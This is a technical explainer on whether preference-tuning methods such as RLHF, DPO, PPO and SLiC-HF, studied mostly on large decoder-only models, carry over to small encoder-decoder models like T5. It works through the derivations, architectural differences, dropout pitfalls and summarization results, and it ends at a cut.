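# Do preference-tuning findings from large decoder-only models transfer to small encoder-decoder models?

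## What are preference tuning, encoder-decoder models and transfer?

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two outputs for the same input, and training makes outputs like the better one more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of what researchers believe about preference tuning comes from chat models with billions of parameters that use the decoder-only transformer design. Many translation and summarization models in use are far smaller and have a different design, the encoder-decoder transformer, so findings from large chat models may not hold for them.

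### One article, two architectures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input $x$ and whatever part of the output already exists, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A model might summarize the short news article "The bank collapsed on Tuesday. Engineers blamed the swollen river." as "River bank collapses". If it gives "River" a probability of 0.2, "bank" 0.5 after "River", and "collapses" 0.6 after "River bank", the whole summary has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06, ignoring the token that ends the text. All forms of preference tuning raise or lower probabilities like this one.

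A decoder-only model such as GPT, Llama or Gemma treats the article and the summary as one sequence and passes it through one stack of layers. In each layer, attention recomputes every token's internal representation as a weighted average over the tokens in the sequence. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel et al., 2019), the paper that introduced T5, writes this as $y_i = \sum_j w_{i,j} x_j$. A "causal mask" sets $w_{i,j}$ to zero whenever $j > i$, so no token can draw on a later one. If an article begins with "The bank" and mentions "river" later, the representation of "bank" can't use "river" to distinguish a riverbank from a financial institution. The model can still connect the two words, because "river" can attend to "bank" and the summary's tokens can attend to both.

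In an encoder-decoder model, a first stack, the encoder, processes the article without a causal mask. Every token of the article attends to every other, so the representation of "bank" already reflects "river". The encoder runs once and produces one vector per article token. A second stack, the decoder, then writes the summary token by token. At each step it attends to the summary so far, with a causal mask as before, and to all of the encoder's vectors through a separate operation called cross-attention. T5 handles many tasks this way. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), its encoder receives a task description such as "Summarize" followed by the article, and its decoder predicts the summary.

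The prefix language model is an intermediate design with a single stack like GPT's but no causal mask over the input. It helps distinguish two features that encoder-decoder models combine, because it has full visibility of the input but doesn't use separate parameters to process the input and generate the output.

The two architectures usually come with different pretraining. GPT-style models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, while T5 learned to fill gaps in text. In an example from Raffel and colleagues, training removes "for inviting" and "last" from the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", leaves a marker in each gap, and has the decoder produce only the missing pieces.

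### RLHF in three stages

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out what became the standard procedure for preference tuning and applied it to GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers trained the model on about 13,000 prompts to make those answers as probable as possible. For a summarizer, this stage is ordinary training on pairs of articles and summaries. A small encoder-decoder project can stop after this stage and have a usable system.

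The second stage fits a reward model, which takes an input and an output and returns a single number, the score. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Four outputs yield six pairwise comparisons and nine yield 36. To turn comparisons into scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, builds it up from the idea that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ allows the scores $r_i$ to be any real numbers, which is what a neural network naturally produces. For a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, this gives

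$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the judgements people gave, which means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. In practice, the reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes of policy.

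Bradley-Terry is an approximation. It implies that preferences depend only on the difference between two scores and that they are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should mostly prefer A to C. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the theory, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that real judgements violate both conditions. People disagree with one another, and one person may focus on accuracy in one comparison and style in the next.

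In the third stage the model under training, now called the policy, writes outputs of its own. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

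Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over outputs sampled from the policy, so it grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It was trained on a limited set of outputs, mostly from the SFT model, and a policy that moves far from them can produce poor text that the reward model scores highly.

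### What DPO and RLAIF change

Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, drops the reward model and reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss that widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs, each measured relative to the reference model. Lambert stresses in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF and can use the same data. PPO is an online method that learns from outputs the current policy has just written, while standard DPO is offline and learns from a fixed set that other models, or earlier versions of the same one, may have written. But DPO needs less compute and is much easier to program, and developers have used it for many open chat models, including Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu series.

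In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the answers instead of a person, sometimes using a written list of principles. The later training steps can stay the same. According to Calvin University's course notes, *Training Pipeline*, AI judgements cost less, but the trained model inherits the judge's biases. The biases Lambert lists include favouring longer answers and answers that resemble the judge's own. AI judgements work just as well as input to DPO, and this combination is now common. Lambert reports that in most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training, a frontier model chose the preferred answers. Some developers skip the judging altogether. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the preferred answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger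 model writes better.

### Why the question arises

According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoder models for general-purpose use, though encoder-decoder models can still have an advantage on tasks with a clearly separate input and output. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute the shift mostly to the success of the GPT models and note that it happened without a rigorous comparison of the two designs at different scales.

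Encoder-decoder models, the older design, are still used for narrower tasks. *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* (2026) says encoder-decoder systems dominated past research on rewriting text. They also suit cheap hardware. In 2025 Microsoft put Mu, an encoder-decoder model with 330 million parameters, on its Copilot+ laptops to power an assistant for the Windows settings menu (*Introducing Mu language model and how it enabled the agent in Windows*, 2025). Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) write in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* that real applications still use these models widely for their efficiency, yet research on large encoder-decoder models gets "little to no attention".

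| Family | Architecture | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (Google) | encoder-decoder | 60M, 220M, 770M, 2.8B, 11B |
| BART (Facebook, now Meta) | encoder-decoder | about 140M and 400M |
| NLLB (Meta; translation) | encoder-decoder | 600M, 1.3B, 3.3B, 54.5B |
| Mu (Microsoft) | encoder-decoder | 330M |
| T5Gemma 2 (Google) | encoder-decoder | 270M-270M, 1B-1B, 4B-4B |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | decoder-only | 1.3B, 6B, 175B |
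| Gemma 3 (Google) | decoder-only | 270M to 27B |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | decoder-only | 8B, 70B, 405B |

"Small" here means up to about 3 billion parameters. In T5Gemma 2's size labels, "1B-1B" means that the encoder and decoder are each modelled on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They share one table of word embeddings, so the text part of the model has about 1.7 billion parameters rather than 2 billion.

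The decoder-only Gemma 3 models went through reinforcement learning after pretraining. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) gave their encoder-decoder descendants only light supervised tuning to illustrate the models' potential, and left reinforcement learning for others to try. Anyone who wants to preference-tune such a model has to use a method developed on decoder-only models.

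Some preference-tuning ideas have moved from encoder-decoder models to decoder-only ones. SLiC-HF, which Lambert counts as the first modern DPO-type algorithm, came out of experiments on T5, an encoder-decoder model.

### Five things that could transfer

"Does it transfer?" is too loose a question to answer, because a finding about preference tuning has several parts and they can come apart.

- The direction of an effect. Preference tuning improves on SFT in a large chat model, and it also does so in a small translator.
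- The ranking of methods. If PPO beats DPO in one setting, it beats it in the other.
- The size of the gain. The improvement over SFT is about as large.
- The hyperparameters. The learning rate, the KL coefficient $\beta$ and the number of passes over the data that worked in one setting work in the other.
- The failure modes. The same things go wrong. Examples are over-optimization, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, and likelihood displacement, where DPO lowers the probability of the preferred outputs along with the rejected ones.

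In a hypothetical case, DPO might improve a 220-million-parameter summarizer, as it does a chat model, so the direction of the effect would transfer. But the improvement might be only a third as large and require a quite different learning rate. Calling that a success or a failure of transfer would leave out most of what a practitioner needs to know.

Of the five, hyperparameters are the most likely to mislead, because when they fail to transfer, it can look as if the direction of the finding failed to transfer. According to Lambert, DPO caught on only after practitioners worked out that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Someone who tried it at an ordinary rate before then could have wrongly concluded that it did not work. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* guarded against this by searching for a new learning rate while reusing the Gemma 2 recipe for both SFT and RLHF. If a study copies a chat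 model's settings onto T5 and finds no benefit, the result reflects the settings at least as much as the method.

The sizes of gains are also hard to compare because the two fields measure different things. Chat researchers usually report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the tuned model's output to a baseline's. Summarization and translation researchers often report how closely an output matches a reference text. These measures can't be converted into each other.

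### Architecture, size and task

Suppose a finding from a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model does not hold for a 220-million-parameter T5 summarizer. The models differ in architecture, task and size (by a factor of about 300), and any of these differences could explain the result.

The difference in task is the easiest to overlook. Contractors labeled about 57% of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model as open-ended generation or brainstorming, 4.2% as summarization and 1.9% as extraction of information. A request for a story has many good answers, which leaves judges a lot of room to reward tone and length. A summary has to stick to its article, and a translation is even more constrained. After SFT, a model's outputs on these tasks may give judges less to choose between, and that would be true of a decoder-only model too.

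Raffel and colleagues explain why it is hard to hold size fixed while changing the architecture. An encoder-decoder model with $L$ layers in each stack has roughly as many parameters as a decoder-only model with $2L$ layers. But it takes about as much computation to run as a decoder-only model with $L$ layers, because each token passes through only one stack, with the article's tokens going through the encoder and the summary's through the decoder. An experimenter can match parameters or computation but not both, and the choice can shift a comparison as much as a twofold difference in size would.

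Models that differ in architecture also tend to differ in age. T5 was trained on about 1 trillion tokens of web text in 2019, while the Gemma 2 data contained 8 trillion tokens. Comparing T5 with a recent decoder-only model therefore partly compares two generations of pretraining. The encoder-decoder Gemma models largely avoid this problem because they start from the weights of the decoder-only models they would be compared with. The cleanest evidence on the effect of size alone comes from training one model family on one task at several scales, which is possible with T5 because its models range from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

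## Does the architecture change what the training methods do?

DPO and PPO use the same formulas for T5 as for Llama, because both methods work from the probabilities a model assigns to outputs, and both architectures provide these. The architecture still affects how good the reference model is, how a weight update changes the probabilities, and how much computation each step takes, none of which the formulas specify.

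### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The RLHF objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues) starts from that solution. Lambert writes out the full algebra, and the main steps are short.

The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's outputs, so for a given input $x$ the two terms merge into one:

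$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right]$$

Now define a new distribution, in which $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1:

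$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

After this substitution, the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one output's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e \approx 2.7$.

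This solution isn't directly usable, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. DPO gets around the problem by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two rewards for the same input matters, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels. Nothing is lost by this. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the input imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and make the recorded judgements as probable as possible:

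$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,(u_w - u_l)$$

Here $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected outputs. An output's log-ratio is its log-probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $m$ is the margin. Its gradient leads directly to that of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

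A training step updates the model to raise the preferred output's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. Each pair's contribution is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, which is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

DPO works with both T5-small and GPT-2 because its derivation doesn't depend on layers, masks or attention. For each comparison, a program needs four numbers, the log-probabilities of two outputs under the model being trained and under a reference model. Each is a sum of token log-probabilities, which both architectures supply, as the formulas for the two models in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) show. IPO and SLiC-HF also work with either architecture, since Raheja and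 Pochhi show that they apply other functions to the same margin $m$, $(m-1)^2$ for IPO and $\max(0, 1-m)$ for SLiC-HF.

Software support is more limited. TRL is a widely used library for preference tuning, but according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the trainer accepts only causal language models, which excludes T5. EasyDeL, another training library, has an encoder-decoder setting in its DPO configuration. The choice of library may therefore deter someone with a BART summarizer before they consider any machine learning question.

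### How the loss can fall while the preferred output becomes less likely

Take one comparison and set $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the preferred output's log-ratio has fallen by 2 nats and the rejected one's by 6. (A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, and a fall of one nat divides a probability by 2.7.) Then

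$$m = 0.1 \times (-2) - 0.1 \times (-6) = 0.4, \qquad -\log \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.513$$

The loss has improved, but the preferred output is only $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ times as likely as before, and the rejected output is about 0.0025 times as likely. If the preferred output was the summary "River bank collapses" and had a probability of 0.06, its probability is now about 0.008. The probability taken from these two outputs must go to others, which could be better summaries or nonsense, since the loss doesn't depend on which outputs receive it.

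A policy that raised the log-probability of the preferred output by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected one by 2 would have the same margin and the same loss. DPO has no term that favours this better outcome. The pair also continues to contribute to the gradient, since its weight $\sigma(-m)$ has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.4.

This is likelihood displacement, and the arithmetic behind it is the same for both architectures. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces the drift to how closely the model's internal vectors for different outputs align. Those vectors depend on the architecture and its pretraining, so some networks may be more prone to displacement than others.

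### PPO needs one more ingredient

PPO treats each token as a separate decision. After the policy has written an output, training compares each token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that produced it:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each token also gets an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, an estimate of how much better or worse things turned out than one would have expected at that point. PPO maximizes

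$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, a token with an advantage of 1 contributes $\rho_t$ until the ratio reaches 1.2. Above that, its contribution is constant, so its gradient is zero. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive for large changes. Clipping still allows corrections. If the ratio is 1.5 and the advantage is $-1$, the minimum is the unclipped value, $-1.5$, and the gradient still pushes the token's probability back down.

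The reward used to compute these advantages already includes the KL penalty, as described in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarization. PPO and DPO therefore have the same optimum, $\pi^*$, when they use the same reward and reference model.

The extra component is a value function $V(x, y_{<t})$, which predicts the eventual reward from the input and the output so far. Training fits it by reducing the squared error $(V - V_{\mathrm{targ}})^2$ (*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2024). Generalized advantage estimation then combines the predictions with the actual rewards to produce the advantages (*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2026).

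The value function is the only part of PPO's policy update not computed from output probabilities or the reward. It needs a vector for every partial output, which the decoder in either architecture produces. Rafailov and colleagues show that the term the value function approximates doesn't change the optimal policy, though leaving that term out can make the gradient noisy enough to make learning unstable. A poor value function therefore makes the optimal policy harder to reach.

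### What the formulas leave out

An architectural difference can change the optimum, the path training takes to it, or only the computing resources required. The optimum $\pi^*$ depends on the reference model and the reward, so changing either one changes $\pi^*$. The architecture also matters because a real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. The path depends on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which runs through every layer of the network.

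| Difference | Should mainly change | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional reading of the input | optimum | ablation after SFT |
| Cross-attention | path | pretraining experiments |
| Separate encoder and decoder weights | path | none; untested argument |
| Span corruption or next-token prediction | optimum and path | comparison after SFT, with a confound |
| Dropout | path | reinforcement learning on control tasks |
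| Position of the reward head | optimum | classification tests |
| Position of the value head | path | none; untested argument |
| Reuse of the encoded input | cost | response times of finished models |

Comparisons of matched Gemma models measure the combined effect of several of these differences, so they help someone choose a model but don't show which differences cause the effect.

### Reading the input and attending to it

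Bidirectional reading matters most when the end of an input changes the meaning of its beginning. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in Gemma 3, which turns an image into 256 tokens that can't attend to a question placed after them. Gemma 3 therefore represents the image the same way whatever the question is. T5Gemma 2 passes the image and question through its encoder together, so the question can influence how it represents the image. A decoder-only model has the same problem with an article followed by an instruction to summarize only the financial news. Putting the instruction first removes part of its disadvantage.

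In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of bidirectional reading by giving the encoder of their 2B-2B model a causal mask. The model's average score fell by 4.1 points on the benchmarks for pretrained models and by 4.7, to 41.7, on those for instruction-tuned models. The masked version still scored 2.7 points higher than the decoder-only Gemma 2 2B on the second set, so something besides bidirectional reading was helping. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang and colleagues let a decoder-only model read its input bidirectionally during fine-tuning, and it improved significantly. Much of the benefit seems to come from bidirectional reading rather than from having a separate encoder.

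The gains in both papers come from supervised training. They imply a better reference model, and hence a different $\pi^*$, but not a larger gain from preference tuning. Preference tuning might add less, because a model that processes its input well may make fewer of the errors that comparisons could correct, but this is an untested guess.

Cross-attention is a subtler difference. T5's decoder computes it separately from self-attention, with its own weights, and the attention given to the article always sums to 1. In a decoder-only model, the article and the summary so far share that total, so more attention to one means less to the other. Zhang and colleagues moved T5Gemma 2 towards the decoder-only arrangement by merging self-attention and cross-attention, partly because this made it easier to start from Gemma 3's weights. A result for T5 therefore may not hold for T5Gemma 2, even though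 both are encoder-decoder models.

Both architectures give the decoder access to the whole input, so there is little reason to expect a different optimum. The path to it could differ, because the gradients reach the input's representation by different routes. Zhang and colleagues pretrained both architectures from scratch, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The encoder-decoder models were less stable, so the researchers added a normalization step after attention. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* reports a smaller problem with the new cross-attention weights needed to join a 9-billion-parameter encoder to a 2-billion-parameter decoder. Training those weights alone for the first 1,000 steps gave a score of 62.5 on two benchmarks, against 61.8 with no warmup and 60.2 with 5,000 steps. The gaps are small and come from preliminary runs. The cross-attention weights are already trained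 by the time preference tuning starts, so this problem may not recur.

### Separate weights for reading and writing

A decoder-only model uses one set of weights to process the article and write the summary. A DPO step that makes a bad summary less likely therefore also slightly changes how the model represents articles. With an encoder-decoder model, a developer can freeze the encoder and preference-tune only the decoder.

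Freezing the encoder might protect the model's comprehension while training on preference comparisons adjusts its style. It might also stop training from fixing summaries that are wrong because the encoder represented the article badly, which would make the best reachable policy worse. Both arguments are untested. T5 and T5Gemma 2 use a single table of word embeddings for the encoder and decoder, so keeping the encoder fixed requires freezing that table too.

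### What pretraining leaves behind

T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, so its decoder got little training in writing continuous text, which a GPT-style model does throughout pretraining. T5 has to learn much of that during SFT, and the SFT model then becomes the reference model for DPO.

DPO could work poorly when the outputs being compared come from a different model. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated for outputs to which the reference model assigns very low probability. If a developer tunes a small T5 on pairs of summaries written by a much larger chat model, T5 might assign very low probability to both summaries in every pair, and the implicit reward would be least reliable for exactly those comparisons. This argument is plausible but untested, and it would also apply to a weak decoder-only model.

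In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained the same encoder-decoder models with either prefix language modelling, in which the decoder continues a text, or UL2, a mixture of gap-filling tasks. On instruction-tuning benchmarks after SFT, the 2B-2B model scored 46.4 with prefix language modelling and 42.4 with UL2. UL2 did better on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that they ran as classification, scoring 90.5 against 88.3. If that pattern held for preference tuning, UL2 would suit the reward model and prefix language modelling would suit the policy. But only the prefix language modelling runs also learned from a stronger model's predicted probabilities, so the 4-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. At smaller sizes, the objective that scored higher on the instruction-tuning benchmarks changed from one size to the next.

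SFT may also erase much of the difference. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, the encoder-decoder models were far worse than the decoder-only ones at following prompts right after pretraining, but about as good after instruction tuning. However, they were pretrained to continue text, so this result doesn't show whether a model pretrained to fill in gaps would also catch up.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which reduces overfitting. It is a training setting rather than part of the architecture, but older encoder-decoder recipes tend to include it. Raffel and colleagues trained T5 with a dropout rate of 10%. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* used no dropout in pretraining and 5% in fine-tuning for both architectures.

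Dropout randomly switches off units in each pass through a network. This is harmless in supervised training, but PPO and DPO compare probabilities from two passes, and if each pass switches off different units, the probabilities differ even before any training. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in untrained networks by taking the most likely action in one pass and computing its log-probability in another. With 10% dropout, the average log-probability fell from $-0.83$ to $-0.84$ in a simple three-layer network and from $-0.83$ to $-1.14$ in a four-layer GPT. The GPT's drop of 0.31 nats corresponds to a PPO ratio of about 0.73, which is outside PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

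Hausknecht and Wagener then trained the small GPT with PPO to control a simulated running robot. With ordinary dropout, it never did better than chance. When they stored the pattern of disabled units and reused it for the update, training was stable at every dropout rate they tried. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from a tiny network on a control task, so it is a weak guide to how large the effect would be in a T5 summarizer after SFT.

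The usual remedy is to turn dropout off. Huang and colleagues did so in all three stages of RLHF, because otherwise the KL penalty is unreliable and PPO's ratios don't start at 1. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open chat models, also sets dropout to zero for the reward model and reinforcement learning. It warns that large enough discrepancies could cause PPO to clip every ratio, leaving no gradient. TRL and EasyDeL disable dropout by default for DPO.

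Someone who adapts an old T5 training script doesn't get this default. As a made-up example, if dropout is on in the policy but off in the reference model, and it lowers each token's log-probability by 0.05 nats on average, a preferred output of 40 tokens starts with a log-ratio of $-2$ and a rejected output of 20 tokens with $-1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $-0.1$ before the first update, because log-ratios are summed over tokens and the preferred output is longer. Such a failure would look like evidence against DPO on encoder-decoder models, even though the dropout setting caused it.

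### Where the reward and value heads go

A reward model's scoring layer, or head, computes the score from a single internal vector. In a decoder-only model, the natural choice is the last token's vector, because only that token can attend to the whole input and output. Huang and colleagues read the score at the token that marks the end of the text. In one of their examples, the head gave $-4.87$ at the first token of a response and 0.65 at the last, so reading the score at the wrong token would produce a quite different reward.

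In an encoder-decoder reward model, the reward head can sit on the decoder's last token, much as it does in a decoder-only model. Alternatively, the article and summary can both go into the encoder, where every word of each can attend to every word of the other, and the decoder is hardly needed. This choice affects the optimum because a different reward model gives a different $r$.

Evidence from classification favours the encoder. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained encoder-only and decoder-only models with the same recipe, and a 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Checking a summary against its article is a similar task. But MNLI's sentences are short and its labels fairly clear, while a reward model has to rank two acceptable outputs by quality. The reward model also doesn't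 need the same architecture as the policy. A developer can score a T5 model's summaries with a decoder-only reward model, because the reward model takes plain text as input.

The value head must go on the decoder, because its prediction at a given token may depend only on the output up to that point. An encoder that had processed the finished output would give it information about tokens the policy had yet to choose, which would bias the advantages. TRL's README has listed separate value-head classes for causal and sequence-to-sequence models, so PPO has had software support for T5 that the current DPO trainer lacks. Whether value functions are harder to fit on one kind of decoder than on the other is untested.

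### Encoding the input once

DPO needs the probabilities of two outputs for every input, and PPO may sample several. An encoder-decoder model can encode the article once and reuse the result for every output. For a 512-token article and two 50-token summaries, the encoder processes 512 tokens and the decoder 100. With $L$ layers in each stack, that is $612L$ token-layer steps, excluding cross-attention. A decoder-only model with $L$ layers that reprocesses the article for each summary takes $2 \times 562 \times L = 1{,}124L$ steps.

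The reduction of almost half comes partly from how the program is written. Huang and colleagues joined the post to each summary separately when training their decoder-only reward models. But under a causal mask, the post's vectors don't depend on the summary that follows, so a program can store and reuse them in a decoder-only model too. A developer can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once before DPO starts, because that model never changes. This works equally well for both architectures, and Lambert says it halves peak memory use.

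Encoder-decoder models have a more distinctive advantage when the decoder is smaller than the encoder. In tests on school mathematics questions, Zhang and colleagues found that a model with a 9-billion-parameter encoder and a 2-billion-parameter decoder took about as long to answer as Gemma 2 2B. PPO has to generate fresh outputs throughout training, so a small decoder should reduce the compute it needs, though by how much is untested. Unless the developer freezes the encoder, however, each update makes the stored encodings out of date, and the gradient has to pass back through all 9 billion encoder parameters.

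## What has preference tuning done for small summarization and translation models?

Preference tuning has improved T5, BART and NLLB models with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer. In summarization, people preferred the tuned models' output by wide margins. The gains in translation look smaller, and most of the evidence for them comes from automatic metrics. Several of these experiments used a far larger model to judge outputs during training, which makes it harder to tell what a developer with only small models could achieve.

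### SLiC-HF on T5

The best-documented case is the summarization of Reddit posts with T5-Large (770 million parameters). *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) first fine-tuned the model on 117,000 posts with reference summaries. For preference data, it reused 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for its 2020 work on summarization, in which the summaries were written by other models.

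Their loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term, a hinge loss, falls to zero once the preferred summary's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\delta$. Zhao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1, so a pair stops contributing to this term when the preferred summary is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. In DPO, a pair's weight shrinks but never reaches zero. The second term is supervised training on a target summary $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It keeps the policy near the SFT model, as a KL penalty would, but without a frozen copy of the weights. It should also limit likelihood displacement, because it directly raises the probability of a good summary.

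The method has two variants. In the sample-and-rank variant, the SFT model writes eight summaries of each post. A ranking model takes the post and two summaries and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one. The eight summaries go through a knockout tournament, and each of its seven matches becomes a training pair. The direct variant trains directly on OpenAI's human comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues counted how often the ranking model chose T5-Large's summary over the reference:

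| Training | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.96% | 23.6 |
| More SFT, on summaries people preferred | 51.65% | 31.2 |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples | 65.43% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.92% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | 86.21% | 38.0 |

Most of the gain came from contrasting good summaries with bad ones, and training on good summaries alone captured less than half of it. An 11-billion-parameter T5 went from 62.34% to 96.10% with the sample-and-rank variant. The smaller model gained more percentage points, 41 against 34, but the larger one could have gained at most 38. On the log-odds scale, which Bradley-Terry scores use, the larger model gained more, about 2.7 against 2.0.

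These win rates are probably too high, because the same ranking model chose the training pairs and determined the wins. The human evaluation is more informative. Crowd workers saw four summaries for each of 100 posts and picked the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73% of the time. They picked the reference 13% of the time, the SFT model's summary 5%, and the summary from the model with further SFT 5%. They also judged 96.6% of the SLiC-HF summaries factual, compared with 94.9% for the SFT model.

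### A 770-million-parameter model against a 6-billion-parameter one

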